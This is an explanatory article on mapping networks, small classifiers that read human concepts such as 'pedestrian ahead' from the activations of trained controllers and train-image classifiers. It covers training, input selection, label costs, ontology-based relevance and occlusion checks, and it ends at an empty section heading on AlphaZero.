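# Mapping networks: reading human concepts from the inside of learned controllers

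## Why the decisions of a learned controller are hard to read

A mapping network is a small neural network that predicts, from the internal activity of a larger trained network, whether the larger network's input has some property that people have a name for, such as "obstacle ahead" or "freight train". De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021) used mapping networks in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI* to explain why image classifiers sorted drawings of trains as they did. In *Towards Explaining Actions of Learning Agents*, Rodrigues, Knorr and colleagues (2023) proposed the same tool for machines that act, such as self-driving vehicles and industrial robots, where a wrong decision can injure someone. Both papers belong to explainable artificial intelligence, which tries to give people usable reasons for what trained systems do. Such reasons are needed because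 of how these systems acquire their behaviour.

### Agents, controllers and how they learn

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its controller, usually called a policy in the technical literature, turns each observation into an action. For example, a wheeled delivery robot that carries meals along the pavement has a camera that supplies several images a second. For each image, the controller produces a speed and a steering angle. *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (2026) describes a robot of this sort that travels past pedestrians and street vendors. Its controller learned from recordings of people driving the robot by remote control.

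In older designs, an engineer wrote the braking rule by hand, such as "if the nearest object is closer than one metre, stop", and anyone puzzled by a sudden halt could look it up. Many current designs are end-to-end, meaning that a neural network maps the camera image directly to the action, so there is no such rule to look up. *From Imitation to Alignment* (2026) lists doing without explicit maps and heavyweight sensors as an advantage of this approach.

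Controllers of this kind learn either by reward or by imitation. In training by reward, or reinforcement learning, the agent starts in some state, chooses an action, arrives in a new state and receives a number, the reward (Saulières, 2025, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). A robot's designers might grant one point for every metre of progress and subtract a hundred for a collision. Formally, the problem consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R(s, a) and a transition function p that gives the probability of each next state. Training searches for the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. *Towards Autonomous Micromobility through Scalable Urban Simulation* (2025) reports training a delivery robot from COCO Robotics this way in a simulator of city streets.

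Training by imitation starts from a record of what a competent driver did. Behavioural cloning, the simplest version, treats the record as a list of pairs (sᵢ, aᵢ), each a situation and the driver's action in it. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes this as ordinary supervised learning, or learning from examples labelled with the right answer. If π(a | s) is the probability that the controller gives to action a in situation s, training adjusts the network to minimise the average of −log π(aᵢ | sᵢ), which makes the driver's recorded actions probable. Inverse reinforcement learning, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents alongside cloning, is less direct. It first infers from the demonstrations what reward the driver seemed to be pursuing, then finds a policy that maximises that reward.

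A cloned controller can match the recordings closely and still fail on the street. *Physical AI* (2026) attributes this to small errors that carry the robot into situations the demonstrations never covered. A robot that has drifted ten centimetres towards the kerb sees it from an angle that never occurred when humans were driving, and training did not constrain what the robot does there. Good scores on recorded data therefore don't show how the robot will behave on the street, which is one reason to look inside the controller.

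Neither training method explicitly teaches the robot what a pedestrian is. The reward penalises collisions, and the cloning procedure penalises failing to brake where the driver braked. Both evaluate only the robot's actions, so anything the network learns to compute about pedestrians between the image and the brake command is unlabelled.

### What the numbers show when the robot brakes

Suppose the robot is moving at walking pace when a child steps out from behind a parked van. The robot brakes, and an engineer wants to know why.

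The image enters the network as a long list of numbers, the brightness values of its pixels. A unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by weights that training has fixed, adds up the results and, in a common design, replaces a negative total by zero:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The number a is the unit's activation for that image. The next layer performs the same kind of calculation on the activations of the first, and so on until the last layer outputs a braking command, such as 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1.

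The engineer can print every activation, and the printout might begin 0.00, 2.31, 0.47, 0.00, 1.08. The activations of any one layer, together with the weights that follow, determine the command exactly, so in one sense the printout explains the braking completely. But nothing in it identifies the child. The 2.31 could be a response to a person, to sudden movement at the edge of the image, or to the shadow of the van, and the engineer can't tell which from the number alone. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite write that such vectors have "no obvious associated declarative meaning", so they don't obviously correspond to any statement that could be true or false.

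A unit's position in the list does not help either. If the engineer swapped two units in an ordinary fully connected layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the controller would behave exactly as before, but the printout would be different. The lists are also long. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite read more than 10,000 activations from each of their train classifiers, which only had to answer a yes-or-no question about a simple drawing.

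In *Finding Concept Representations in Neural Networks with Self-Organizing Maps*, d'Aquin (2023) recalls work in machine vision that found individual units whose activation varies with a texture, a colour or an object. For abstract concepts such as "realist painter", though, d'Aquin examined the activations of whole layers at once. A concept may lie in a pattern across many units, which nobody would spot by reading a list of activation values.

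Rodrigues and colleagues argue that opaque controllers make it harder to predict how an agent will act in unexpected situations. Self-driving cars, for example, sometimes brake for no visible reason, a fault known as phantom braking, and MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (September 2026) notes that neither scientists nor safety drivers may know why. In a review of explainable agents and robots, Sado, Loo and colleagues (2020) link the problem of trust in such machines to deep networks' inability to explain their actions.

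### Concepts, and the rules that connect them

The engineer wants to find a concept in the printout, a property named by people that an input or situation has or lacks, such as "pedestrian ahead", "wet ground" or "kerb on the right". Philosophers and psychologists have no agreed theory of concepts. Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde (2022), in *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts*, adopt the common ground that a person grasps a concept by believing that it has certain properties, and they add that such beliefs can be false or incomplete. So before anyone searches a network for "pedestrian ahead", a person has to decide whether it includes somebody sitting on a bench at the edge of the pavement, and a different decision would mean searching for a different concept.

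Concepts also come at different levels of detail. One could explain the type of a train in a drawing by its lines, squares and circles, or by its passenger cars and freight wagons. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite observe that people are usually used to justifying themselves to each other at one particular level. For the robot, an explanation at that level would be "pedestrian ahead" rather than "dark vertical edge left of centre".

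An ontology is a formal list of concepts with logical rules relating them. It has a part for general rules, which logicians call the TBox, and a part for facts about one particular case, the ABox. In the trains ontology one rule makes any train that is both long and a freight train a "long freight train". A toy ontology for the delivery robot needs only two rules:

- PedestrianAhead ⊑ ObstacleAhead (every situation with a pedestrian ahead is a situation with an obstacle ahead)
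- ObstacleAhead ⊓ MovingForward ⊑ MustBrake (every situation with an obstacle ahead in which the robot is moving forward is one in which it must brake)

We can now add two facts about the scene with the child, s₁, namely PedestrianAhead(s₁) and MovingForward(s₁). A reasoning program can then derive MustBrake(s₁), and the steps of the derivation read like an explanation. If we remove the fact about the pedestrian, the conclusion no longer follows.

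The rules, however, come from people. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite kept their ontology out of the training of the train classifiers, and a delivery robot trained on driving records would never have been given these two rules either. The derivation shows only why a system that followed the rules would brake. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) calls concepts a natural link between learning and reasoning, because a reasoning system can take over once someone has identified the concepts that a network uses. Most of the difficulty is in identifying those concepts.

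### Classifiers and the held-out test

In this approach, the facts about the scene come from a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. A mapping network is a classifier with two categories, concept present and concept absent. Its input is the activations of the main network (the network whose decisions need explaining) rather than the picture.

To make a classifier, people first label a collection of examples. Training then gradually adjusts the classifier's weights to narrow the gap between its outputs and the labels. A classifier with enough weights can simply memorise the labels, so a high score on the training examples proves little. Researchers therefore keep some labelled examples out of training and report accuracy on those, which is called a held-out test. For each concept in their first experiment, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained on 800 examples, used 200 more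 to select the mapping network, and tested it on a further 1,000. The 200 could not also serve as the test, because the network was selected partly for happening to suit them.

An accuracy figure can mislead if the test data are unbalanced or too similar to the training data. The trains experiments used balanced sets, with the concept present in half of the examples, so blind guessing would score about 50%. On a quiet street where one image in twenty shows an obstacle, a classifier that always answered "no obstacle" would score 95% but never detect one. Successive images in robot footage are nearly identical, so a tester who shuffles them before setting some aside will end up testing on near-copies of the training data. Setting aside whole journeys avoids this.

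Even a well-run test provides evidence only about the kinds of inputs it includes. Holmberg and colleagues treat this as a general limit of current machine learning, which in their view generalises only within a well-defined task and to data like the training data. A mapping network trained on dry daylight footage may link the robot's activations to the wrong concepts in snow, perhaps just when the controller itself fails.

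### Three ways to explain the same stop

Saliency methods highlight the parts of the input that most affected the output, here perhaps the patch of the image around the child. Surrogate methods imitate the network with a simpler model, often a decision tree of yes-or-no questions, and explain the decision by tracing how that model reaches it. Concept methods, such as mapping networks, identify human concepts inside the network itself.

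When a saliency method highlights a patch, the viewer still has to guess what about the patch mattered. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite object that these methods provide no language for describing their results. A decision tree trained to imitate the network does provide one, but it describes the tree rather than the network. Saulières reports that when trees imitated an agent playing a Mario game, deeper trees came closer to the agent's performance but were harder to interpret. Reading concepts is meant to describe the original network in words, but people choose the words in advance, and the words may fit the network badly.

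### From a readable concept to a trustworthy agent

Rodrigues and colleagues write that explaining the decisions of the networks that guide agents is important for preventing incorrect behaviour, building trust and providing legal justifications when someone asks for them. Because a mapping network attaches to the controller after training, it can work with agents that learned from rewards or from examples.

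The hope depends on four things: the concept can be read from the activations, the network represents the concept, the agent uses it in deciding, and a person who knows this relies on the agent more wisely. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next.

The held-out test shows whether the concept can be read, so this is the easiest thing to check. The concept is extractable if a mapping network correctly predicts, from the robot's activations, whether a pedestrian is ahead in images from journeys left out of the network's training.

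The claim that the controller represents the concept is stronger. Suppose that pedestrians appear mostly at zebra crossings in all the footage, training and test alike. A mapping network could score well by detecting activity that tracks the painted stripes. It could also compute "pedestrian" itself from raw image information that remains in the activations. According to d'Aquin, the field expects networks to learn relevant abstractions as a side effect of learning a sufficiently complex task, and work on machine vision has confirmed this. The expectation is reasonable, but it does not establish that this robot's controller has learned this concept.

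A controller might also represent the child accurately but brake because of the van. Holmberg and colleagues borrow a distinction from the computer scientist Judea Pearl between the questions "What if I see?" and "What if I do?". A held-out test can answer only the first, because it measures correlation. To show that the controller uses its representation of the child, someone has to alter the activity that encodes the child and check whether the braking changes. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite present their justifications as plausible accounts of how a network might have reached its output, and compare them with the reasons people think up for a choice after making it.

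An operator doesn't need to know the true cause of a robot's stopping as long as some sign reliably predicts it. Such a sign is most likely to fail in unfamiliar situations, which are the ones Rodrigues and colleagues worry about.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite cite earlier studies showing that explanations help users trust a system, make them more likely to act on its output, and help them judge when it is right or wrong. Only the better judgement is good in itself, because more trust in a bad controller is harmful. An operator who sees "pedestrian ahead" next to every sensible stop may become less watchful everywhere, including on the snowy streets where the robot performs worst. MIT News describes the aim of recent work on self-driving cars as "appropriate trust". A more exact term is calibrated trust, which means relying on the agent heavily where it is reliable and little where it is not.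 Measuring it requires experiments on the operators as well as on the network.

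## How a mapping network is built and trained

An engineer who wants to read "pedestrian ahead" from the delivery robot's controller needs the trained controller and images from the robot's camera, each labeled with whether a pedestrian is ahead. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite developed the procedure on their train classifiers, but it can be applied to any trained network whose activations can be recorded.

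### From labelled images to a table of activations

The engineer first freezes the controller's weights. Otherwise, training the mapping network would also change the controller to make the concept easier to read, and the result would describe a different controller from the one deployed.

Next, people label a sample of images. The engineer runs each labelled image through the frozen controller once and records the activations. This gives a table with one row per image, one column per unit, and a final column for the label (1 if the concept is present, 0 if it is absent). The mapping network learns only from this table, so the engineer no longer needs the images.

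The trains experiments used three main networks, each trained on 25,000 drawings to recognise one type of train, called A, B or C. Each classified about 99% of 10,000 further drawings correctly. The drawings varied in the number, size and shape of wagons and wheels, had fragments of photographs as backgrounds, and had some pixels missing. All three networks were convolutional, which means their early layers apply the same small pattern of weights at every position in the image. Their last layers are fully connected, or dense, so each unit there receives every activation from the layer before. In most of their experiments, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite recorded the activations that enter the dense part and those that it produces, between 10,464 and 10,608 numbers per drawing. A table of these activations for 800 training examples has more than eight million entries.

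### What a single neuron computes

Let h stand for one row of the table, without its label. The mapping network computes

p = sigmoid(g(h)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function g turns all the activations into a single score z, which can be any number. The sigmoid converts z into a number p between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the concept is present. A score of zero gives a probability of 0.5.

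The simplest choice for g is one neuron. Like a unit of the controller, it multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results. It also adds a constant, called the bias. Suppose the engineer records only two units, with activations 0.9 and 0.2, and the neuron currently has weights 3 and −1 and a bias of −1. The score is then 3 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.2 − 1 = 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82. This is above the usual cut-off of 0.5, so the mapping network's output is "pedestrian ahead".

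Training needs a measure of how wrong such an answer is. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite used binary cross-entropy, the standard choice for two categories. For a label y, which is 1 or 0, it is

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

If a pedestrian is ahead, y is 1, the second term disappears and the loss is −ln 0.82, about 0.20. If the street is empty, the same answer gives a loss of about 1.7. The loss rises steeply with confidence in a wrong answer, reaching 4.6 for an answer of 0.99 on an empty street.

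Training then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The slope of L with respect to the score is p − y, here −0.18, and the slope for each weight is this value times the weight's activation. With a step size of 0.5, the weights move from 3 to about 3.08 and from −1 to about −0.98, and the bias moves from −1 to about −0.91. The same image now gives a probability of 0.84 and a loss of 0.17. The first weight moved further than the second because its unit was more active. The activations, 0.9 and 0.2, do not change because the controller is frozen.

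Real training repeats this over many examples. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite used Adam, a common algorithm that adapts the step size separately for each weight, with a base rate of 0.001. They also used early stopping, which here ended training after 15 checks without improvement in accuracy or loss on a separate validation set. They repeated each experiment 20 times with different samples and averaged the results, so no reported figure depended on a single sample of training images.

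### When weighing and adding is not enough

A mapping network with one neuron is a linear probe, since it only takes a weighted sum of activations before the sigmoid. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite considered this "in general insufficient" for human-defined concepts like those in an ontology, so they also tried a network with three fully connected layers of 10, 5 and 1 neurons. Neurons in the first two layers replace negative totals with zero, as the controller's units do.

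Extra layers can let a mapping network read concepts that a single neuron cannot. Suppose one unit of the controller has activation 1 when the left side of the pavement is blocked and 0 otherwise, and another does the same for the right side. The engineer wants to read the concept "blocked on one side only". A single neuron with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b would have to give a positive score when only one side is blocked, so w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. It would also have to give a negative score when neither or both sides are blocked, so b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0. Adding the first pair of conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, but adding the second pair gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, so no choice of weights and bias satisfies all four conditions.

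Two intermediate neurons solve the problem. One computes max(0, h₁ − h₂) and the other max(0, h₂ − h₁), so exactly one is active when only one side is blocked, and neither is active otherwise. If a final neuron multiplies their sum by 4 and subtracts 2, the mapping network outputs 0.88 when only one side is blocked and 0.12 otherwise.

A mapping network for a real controller may not need the additional layers, because one of the controller's thousands of units may already respond to one-sided blockage. A single neuron would then be enough. When comparing resource requirements, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite used the validation examples to choose between the two architectures, but they do not report how often they chose each one. Their results therefore show that small mapping networks can read many concepts in the trains, but not how much the additional layers contributed.

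The larger architecture is also more prone to overfitting. With 10,480 inputs, a single neuron has 10,481 adjustable parameters, including the bias. The three-layer version has 104,871, which must be fitted to only 800 examples. Early stopping limits the overfitting. Giving the mapping network fewer inputs is another remedy.

### Finding the units that carry a concept

In *Logic Based Explanations for Neural Networks*, Leite, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues include a selection step between the main network and each mapping network to choose which activations the mapping network receives. Trying every selection is infeasible, because even 100 units have more than 10³⁰ subsets. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite designed a search called Input Reduce that examines only a small fraction of these subsets.

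The search starts at the layer nearest the output. It trains a mapping network on all the units of that layer and measures its accuracy on the validation examples. A ranking method then estimates each unit's importance to the mapping network by disturbing the unit's values and measuring how far performance falls. The search drops the lowest-ranked 20% of the units, trains a new mapping network on the rest, and repeats. After ten cuts, a layer of 1,000 units is down to about 107.

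The search records the best set found so far and replaces it when a new set is more accurate, or equally accurate with fewer units. In the trains experiments, the search moved back one layer after eight cuts without progress. It then added all of that layer's units to the best set and began cutting again, so the final selection could combine units from several layers. The search ended when a whole layer brought no improvement, or when it had reached the first layer.

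De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite ran Input Reduce on four concepts for each main network. The table compares mapping networks that received all the activations that enter the dense part or are produced in it with mapping networks that received only those Input Reduce selected.

| Main network | Concept | Accuracy with all inputs | Inputs kept | Accuracy with kept inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | Has a freight wagon | 93.7% | 453 | 92.6% |
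| Type A | War train | 97.2% | 4 | 99.3% |
| Type A | Empty train | 99.4% | 2 | 99.4% |
| Type A | Has a reinforced car | 99.5% | 4 | 99.3% |
| Type B | Has a freight wagon | 96.8% | 2,374 | 96.3% |
| Type B | Passenger train | 94.9% | 1,107 | 94.3% |
| Type B | Long train | 96.7% | 534 | 97.0% |
| Type B | Freight train | 95.2% | 1,247 | 94.9% |
| Type C | Has a freight wagon | 94.6% | 519 | 95.0% |
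| Type C | Rural train | 98.2% | 7 | 99.2% |
| Type C | Mixed train | 94.8% | 14 | 97.5% |
| Type C | Has a long wagon | 98.1% | 12 | 98.1% |

On average, the selected sets contained about 5% of the original inputs. Accuracy stayed close to its earlier level, with changes ranging from a loss of about one percentage point to a gain of nearly three. The set sizes fell into two distinct groups, with six of the twelve mapping networks needing between 2 and 14 inputs and the other six needing between 453 and 2,374.

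Some of the very small sets belong to concepts that nearly determine the main network's output. In the trains ontology, type A consists of the war trains and the empty trains, so a classifier for type A probably computes something close to both concepts just before its output. But reading passenger trains, one of the two kinds that make up type B, took 1,107 inputs. "Has a freight wagon" took hundreds or thousands of inputs in all three networks, with about five times as many for type B as for type A. How compactly a network encodes a concept seems to depend on the particular network as well as on the concept.

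Using fewer inputs also makes the mapping network much smaller. With four inputs, the three-layer architecture has 111 adjustable numbers instead of 104,871. This may explain why accuracy for war trains rose after the search had removed almost all of the inputs, since the mapping network had far less irrelevant activity to fit by accident.

The selection is a weaker guide to where a concept sits in the network. Leite and colleagues describe Input Reduce as searching for the smallest set of units that gives the highest accuracy, but de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite offer no formal guarantee that it finds one. If two units carry the same information, the search may keep either and drop the other. It also starts from the output and can stop before it reaches the early layers, so early units may be missing from the final set only because the search never tested them. An engineer who found that four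 units suffice to read "pedestrian ahead" would know one set that works, but other sets might work equally well.

### What the labels cost

An engineer could also detect pedestrians by training an ordinary image classifier, which would supply the same labels but not show what is going on inside the controller. If that took less effort, there would be little point in building a mapping network. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite therefore compared the two methods on the twelve concepts in the table above. They trained mapping networks on activations and convolutional networks directly on the drawings, with the same amount of labelled data.

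The researchers varied the number of labelled drawings up to about a thousand, set aside 20% of them for validation, and tested every network on 1,000 further drawings. For each concept, they used the validation drawings to choose the best of 22 convolutional architectures for the networks trained on images, and the better of two architectures for the mapping networks. The mapping networks were still usually more accurate, and their lead was greatest when labels were scarce.

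De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite take this as a sign that the activations are, in a sense, closer to human concepts than the pixels are. But much of the advantage comes from the main network's earlier training. It had already learned from 25,000 labelled drawings how to pick out a train against a photographic background. The mapping network could use that learning, while each convolutional network had to start from scratch with at most about a thousand examples. Anyone who already has the main network, as the robot's owner does, still benefits. The advantage would be smaller over an image network already trained on some other large collection of pictures, which the comparison did not include. For each main network, the comparison also used the four relevant concepts that earlier mapping networks had read most accurately, so all twelve concepts were favourable cases.

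For the robot, finding examples may take more work than labelling them. A balanced sample for "pedestrian ahead" as large as those in the trains experiments (2,000 images) needs 1,000 images with a pedestrian. If only one image in twenty shows one, somebody has to look through about 20,000 images to find them. At five seconds an image, that takes about 28 hours, while labelling just the 2,000 images in the sample would take less than three. Rare concepts such as "child running towards the road" would take far longer, and they may be the ones an operator most wants to read.

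The labels describe the images, so the engineer can reuse them if the manufacturer retrains the controller, running the same images through the new version and recording new activations. The old mapping networks are useless with the new controller, because a unit that responded to pedestrians before retraining may respond to something else afterwards. Training replacements takes computing time but no new labels, at least while the old images still resemble what the robot sees.

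### Reading all the concepts at once

Training one mapping network per concept takes more work as the ontology grows. *RevelioNN*, by Agafonov and Ponomarev, describes a software library that automates this work for convolutional networks with a yes-or-no output. The library works with networks that other people have already trained, provided they are written in the widely used programming framework PyTorch, and it offers three ways to extract a set of concepts.

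Exhaustive search trains a separate mapping network for every combination of layer and concept, which shows how well each layer supports each concept. A main network with 18 layers and an ontology with 11 relevant concepts would need 198 mapping networks. A heuristic search skips combinations that look unpromising, so it may miss the best layer. Simultaneous extraction trains a single larger mapping network that receives activations from all the chosen layers and has one output for each concept.

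A mapping network needs many weights if it takes whole convolutional layers as input. In a common image network, an early layer might produce 64 numbers, called channels, at each point of a 56-by-56 grid, or 200,704 activations in total. Ten neurons connected to all of them would need about two million weights. To reduce this number, Agafonov and Ponomarev put a small decoder between each layer and the mapping network. At every grid point, the decoder computes weighted sums of the channels, using the same weights everywhere, and then averages each sum over the whole grid. A decoder that computes 20 such sums has 1,300 adjustable numbers and passes on 20 values instead of 200,704.

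The simultaneous mapping network joins the outputs of all its decoders and sends them through several shared layers. A separate block for each concept then produces that concept's probability. Agafonov and Ponomarev say that the decoders greatly reduce overfitting, the tendency to fit accidents of the training data. The decoders also remove the need to search for informative units, although an exhaustive search would show the engineer more about where each concept is strongest.

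Averaging can be a problem for a robot because it discards position within the grid. If the activity for a pedestrian moved from the middle of the grid to its left edge, the average would stay the same. A decoder using these averages could therefore support "pedestrian in view" but struggle with "pedestrian ahead", unless position also affects which channels become active or the mapping network receives activations from later, fully connected layers that preserve position. The library's demonstrations use artificial images of geometric shapes and photographs of pizzas, and the task is to detect whether a star or a slice of pepperoni is present anywhere in the image. Agafonov and Ponomarev show individual examples and give no accuracy figures, so the paper documents the tools but doesn't show how the three methods compare.

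### Training with fewer labels

When one network predicts all the concepts, the ontology itself can help train it. In the robot's toy ontology, for instance, a pedestrian ahead always counts as an obstacle ahead. Suppose that for an unlabelled image the mapping network gives "pedestrian ahead" a probability of 0.9 and "obstacle ahead" a probability of 0.3. Even without labels, these probabilities are clearly inconsistent, because an obstacle ahead must be at least as likely as a pedestrian ahead.

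Semantic loss measures the misfit. If we treat the two probabilities as independent, the forbidden combination of a pedestrian and no obstacle has probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The rule therefore holds with probability 0.37, and the semantic loss is −ln 0.37, or about 0.99. If the probability of an obstacle rose to 0.9, the loss would fall to about 0.09. Because the semantic loss needs no labels, training can combine the ordinary loss on a few labelled images with the semantic loss on many unlabelled ones, which is a form of semi-supervised learning. Agafonov and Ponomarev report that simultaneous extraction gives good results with this approach.

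The rule alone does not determine which of the two answers the mapping network should change. Lowering "pedestrian ahead" to 0.1 would reduce the loss to about 0.07 even with a child in plain view, so the network still needs labelled images to learn what each concept means. If mapping networks trained without the ontology give answers that obey its rules, that is some evidence that the controller's activity is organised in a similar way. The same agreement is much weaker evidence when the networks were trained with semantic loss, because that loss rewards obeying the rules.

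Patronilo (2025), in *Justifying the Output of Neural Networks by Guiding the Training with Ontologies*, does without concept labels altogether. He points out that existing datasets usually lack these labels and that creating them takes significant work. He instead trains a new network in two parts, where the first identifies the concepts in the raw data and the second uses them to solve the task. He compares the accuracy of both parts, and of the resulting justifications, with that of mapping networks.

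Removing the labels makes it harder to ensure that an output called "passenger train" tracks passenger trains. For example, a train belongs to type B if it is a passenger train or a long freight train, and this rule works just as well if the network swaps the two. Only further rules or a few labelled examples could tell them apart. The approach also gives up the original advantage of mapping networks, their ability to explain an existing network. An operator of delivery robots would have to replace the robots' existing controller to get explanations.

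Labels cost almost nothing when a robot learns in simulation, because the program that places a virtual pedestrian on the pavement already has the pedestrian's position. It can label every frame, including rare and dangerous scenes that nobody would stage on a real street. The engineer would still need some labelled footage from real streets to check that a mapping network trained on simulated scenes works there.

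### Automated design and the step to agents

Whoever builds a mapping network must also choose how many layers it has and how many neurons go in each layer. The 10-5-1 design suited drawings of trains but may not suit a robot's camera images. Rodrigues and colleagues say that creating mapping networks could become a bottleneck for the whole approach, and report that automated neural architecture search can remove it.

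Architecture search tests network designs systematically instead of relying on the designer's guesses. The engineer specifies a range of possible designs, and a program trains candidates from that range, measures each on validation examples and keeps the best. If a mapping network may have up to three hidden layers, each with 5, 10, 20 or 40 neurons, there are 85 designs, including the one with no hidden layer. Trying them all for 11 concepts would take 935 training runs. That is feasible when each network is tiny, and more efficient search methods use early results to avoid most of the runs.

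The more designs a program tries, the more likely it is that the winner scored best by luck. On 200 validation examples, a mapping network with a true accuracy of 95% will typically score about one and a half percentage points above or below that figure by chance. Among 85 candidates, a lead of a point or two may therefore be due to chance. A held-out test corrects the reported accuracy, but it doesn't prevent the search from choosing a needlessly large network. A large mapping network is more capable of computing the concept itself instead of reading it from the controller.

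Rodrigues and colleagues argue that the approach also applies to agents because mapping networks are attached after training, regardless of how the controller learned. Their abstract gives no accuracies and does not identify the networks on which they tested the search, so it gives no reason to think an agent's controller was among them. In it, they write that the result "paves the way" towards explaining agents' decisions in more advanced cases.

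The argument is mechanically sound, since a controller has activations like any other network, but building the table of activations is harder for an agent than for a classifier of drawings. The same sample of drawings can be used for any classifier, whereas a robot's images depend on where its controller takes it. A controller that keeps to the middle of the pavement will produce few close-up images of the kerb, so the engineer may lack examples of the situations in which a reading would be most useful. Footage from human drivers could fill some of these gaps, although the situations people get into may differ from those the controller steers itself into.

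Some controllers keep a memory of earlier images, so the same view of a parked van can produce different activations depending on whether a child walked behind it a second before. A single image is then not enough to reproduce the activations behind a decision, so the engineer has to replay the whole sequence of observations or record the activations while the robot drives. The engineer also has to decide whether the label "pedestrian ahead" covers only what the camera shows at that moment or also includes the child now hidden behind the van.

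## Which concepts can be read from a trained network

With enough labelled images, an engineer can train a mapping network for any concept, but for some concepts its accuracy will be little better than chance. The delivery robot's controller can do its task without identifying bakeries, for example, so its later layers may have discarded the information needed to identify one. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite proposed that if a concept is relevant to a network's task, a mapping network should be able to read it. To test this, they needed a definition of relevance that did not depend on looking inside the network.

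### What makes a concept relevant

Their definition relies on the ontology. Let T be its general rules, and let A be a set of basic facts about one case x, each of which asserts or denies something. Concept C₁ is relevant to concept C₂ if there is some A for which all of the following hold:

- T and A do not entail C₂(x).
- T, A and C₁(x) together entail C₂(x).
- T, A and C₁(x) do not contradict one another.

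C₁ is relevant to C₂ if, in some situation, the known facts don't determine whether C₂ applies, but learning that C₁ applies is enough to conclude that C₂ does too. In the robot's toy ontology, suppose we know only that the robot is moving forward. We can't yet tell whether it must brake. If we also learn that a pedestrian is ahead, we know that it must, so "pedestrian ahead" is relevant to "must brake".

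The third condition is needed because any statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose we know that a pedestrian is ahead, and the ontology also has a rule that an empty pavement means no pedestrian is ahead. Adding "empty pavement" would contradict the known fact, so "must brake" would follow. Without the third condition, "empty pavement" would count as relevant to braking.

A concept is relevant to a network if it is relevant to a concept that matches one of the network's outputs. The output of the type A train classifier matches the concept "type A train". In the trains ontology, any train with both a reinforced car and a passenger car is a war train, and every war train is type A. So if a train is known to have a passenger car, learning that it also has a reinforced car is enough to conclude that it is type A.

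The formal definition of relevance is narrower than the everyday one. Knowing that the pavement is clear helps an engineer predict that the robot will keep going, but "pavement clear" never helps to derive "must brake", so it doesn't count as relevant. To catch it, the engineer would also have to test for relevance to the opposite conclusion. Relevance also depends entirely on the rules in the ontology. If its author forgot to include that wet ground lengthens the stopping distance, "wet ground" would come out as irrelevant even if the controller brakes earlier in the rain.

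### Eleven concepts in three train classifiers

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tested their rule by trying to read the same 11 concepts from each of the three train classifiers, with 800 labelled training drawings per concept. Four of the concepts were about whether a train has a certain part (a freight wagon, a long wagon, a reinforced car or an open-roof car), and the other seven were kinds of train (war, empty, passenger, long, freight, rural and mixed). The classifiers had learned only from the labels for types A, B and C.

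Mapping networks generally read relevant concepts most accurately and irrelevant ones least accurately. Accuracy for the same concept could also differ between classifiers. Mapping networks read "has a reinforced car" best from the type A classifier and "rural train" best from the type C classifier, in each case the classifier to which the concept is relevant. These comparisons are stronger evidence than the overall ranking because some concepts may be easier to see in a drawing than others, and comparing one concept across classifiers holds that difficulty fixed. No mapping network could extract "has an open-roof car" from any of the three classifiers, and it was relevant to none of them.

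Two results did not fit the pattern. "Has a long wagon" is relevant to type B, yet it was harder to extract from the classifier than its relevance would suggest. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite attribute this to redundancy. Long wagons matter for type B because they can help make a train a passenger train or a long train, and a classifier that has already recognised those two kinds of train no longer needs wagon length. The classifier may still have computed wagon length in an early layer and dropped it later. The mapping networks took their inputs only from the dense part at the end, so the experiment can't distinguish a concept the classifier discarded from one it never computed.

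The other exception was "long train" in the type C classifier. No rule makes it relevant to type C, but most type C trains in the dataset were long, so length was a useful clue during training. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite conclude that biased data can lead a network to learn an irrelevant concept, and they suggest using mapping networks to search for such biases. An engineer could check the robot's network for readable concepts that should be irrelevant to driving.

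A biased dataset can also make a concept readable when the network has not learned it separately. For example, if half of the drawings are type C, and 80% of type C drawings and 40% of the others show long trains, a mapping network that used only the classifier's final answer and predicted "long" for every "type C" would be right about 70% of the time. Showing that the classifier encodes length separately from type would require an accuracy well above this.

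### Covering up parts of the drawing

High accuracy also does not show which part of a drawing a mapping network responds to. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tested this by occlusion: they covered one part of a drawing with a grey square, ran the altered drawing through the classifier, fed the resulting activations to the mapping network and recorded the probability it gave. They repeated this with the square in different positions and mapped where covering the drawing changed the mapping network's output.

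The maps presented match the concepts' definitions. For a train with one passenger car, the probability of "has a passenger car" fell when the square covered that car. For a freight train with exactly two freight wagons, the minimum that the definition requires, covering either wagon changed the answer. For a train with two long wagons, the probability of "has a long wagon" fell only when the square overlapped both, as it should, since one long wagon is enough.

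The researchers made 1,200 such maps, from 12 mapping networks and 100 drawings, and judged by eye that they could understand the map, given the concept, in 94% of the images. They take this as strong evidence that the mapping networks respond to the right features. The result makes it unlikely that the networks relied on the photographic background, but the researchers were assessing their own method and knew which concept each map was meant to show. The 12 networks were also for the relevant concepts that were read best, so the check doesn't cover the weaker readings, where a spurious clue would be more likely.

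### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

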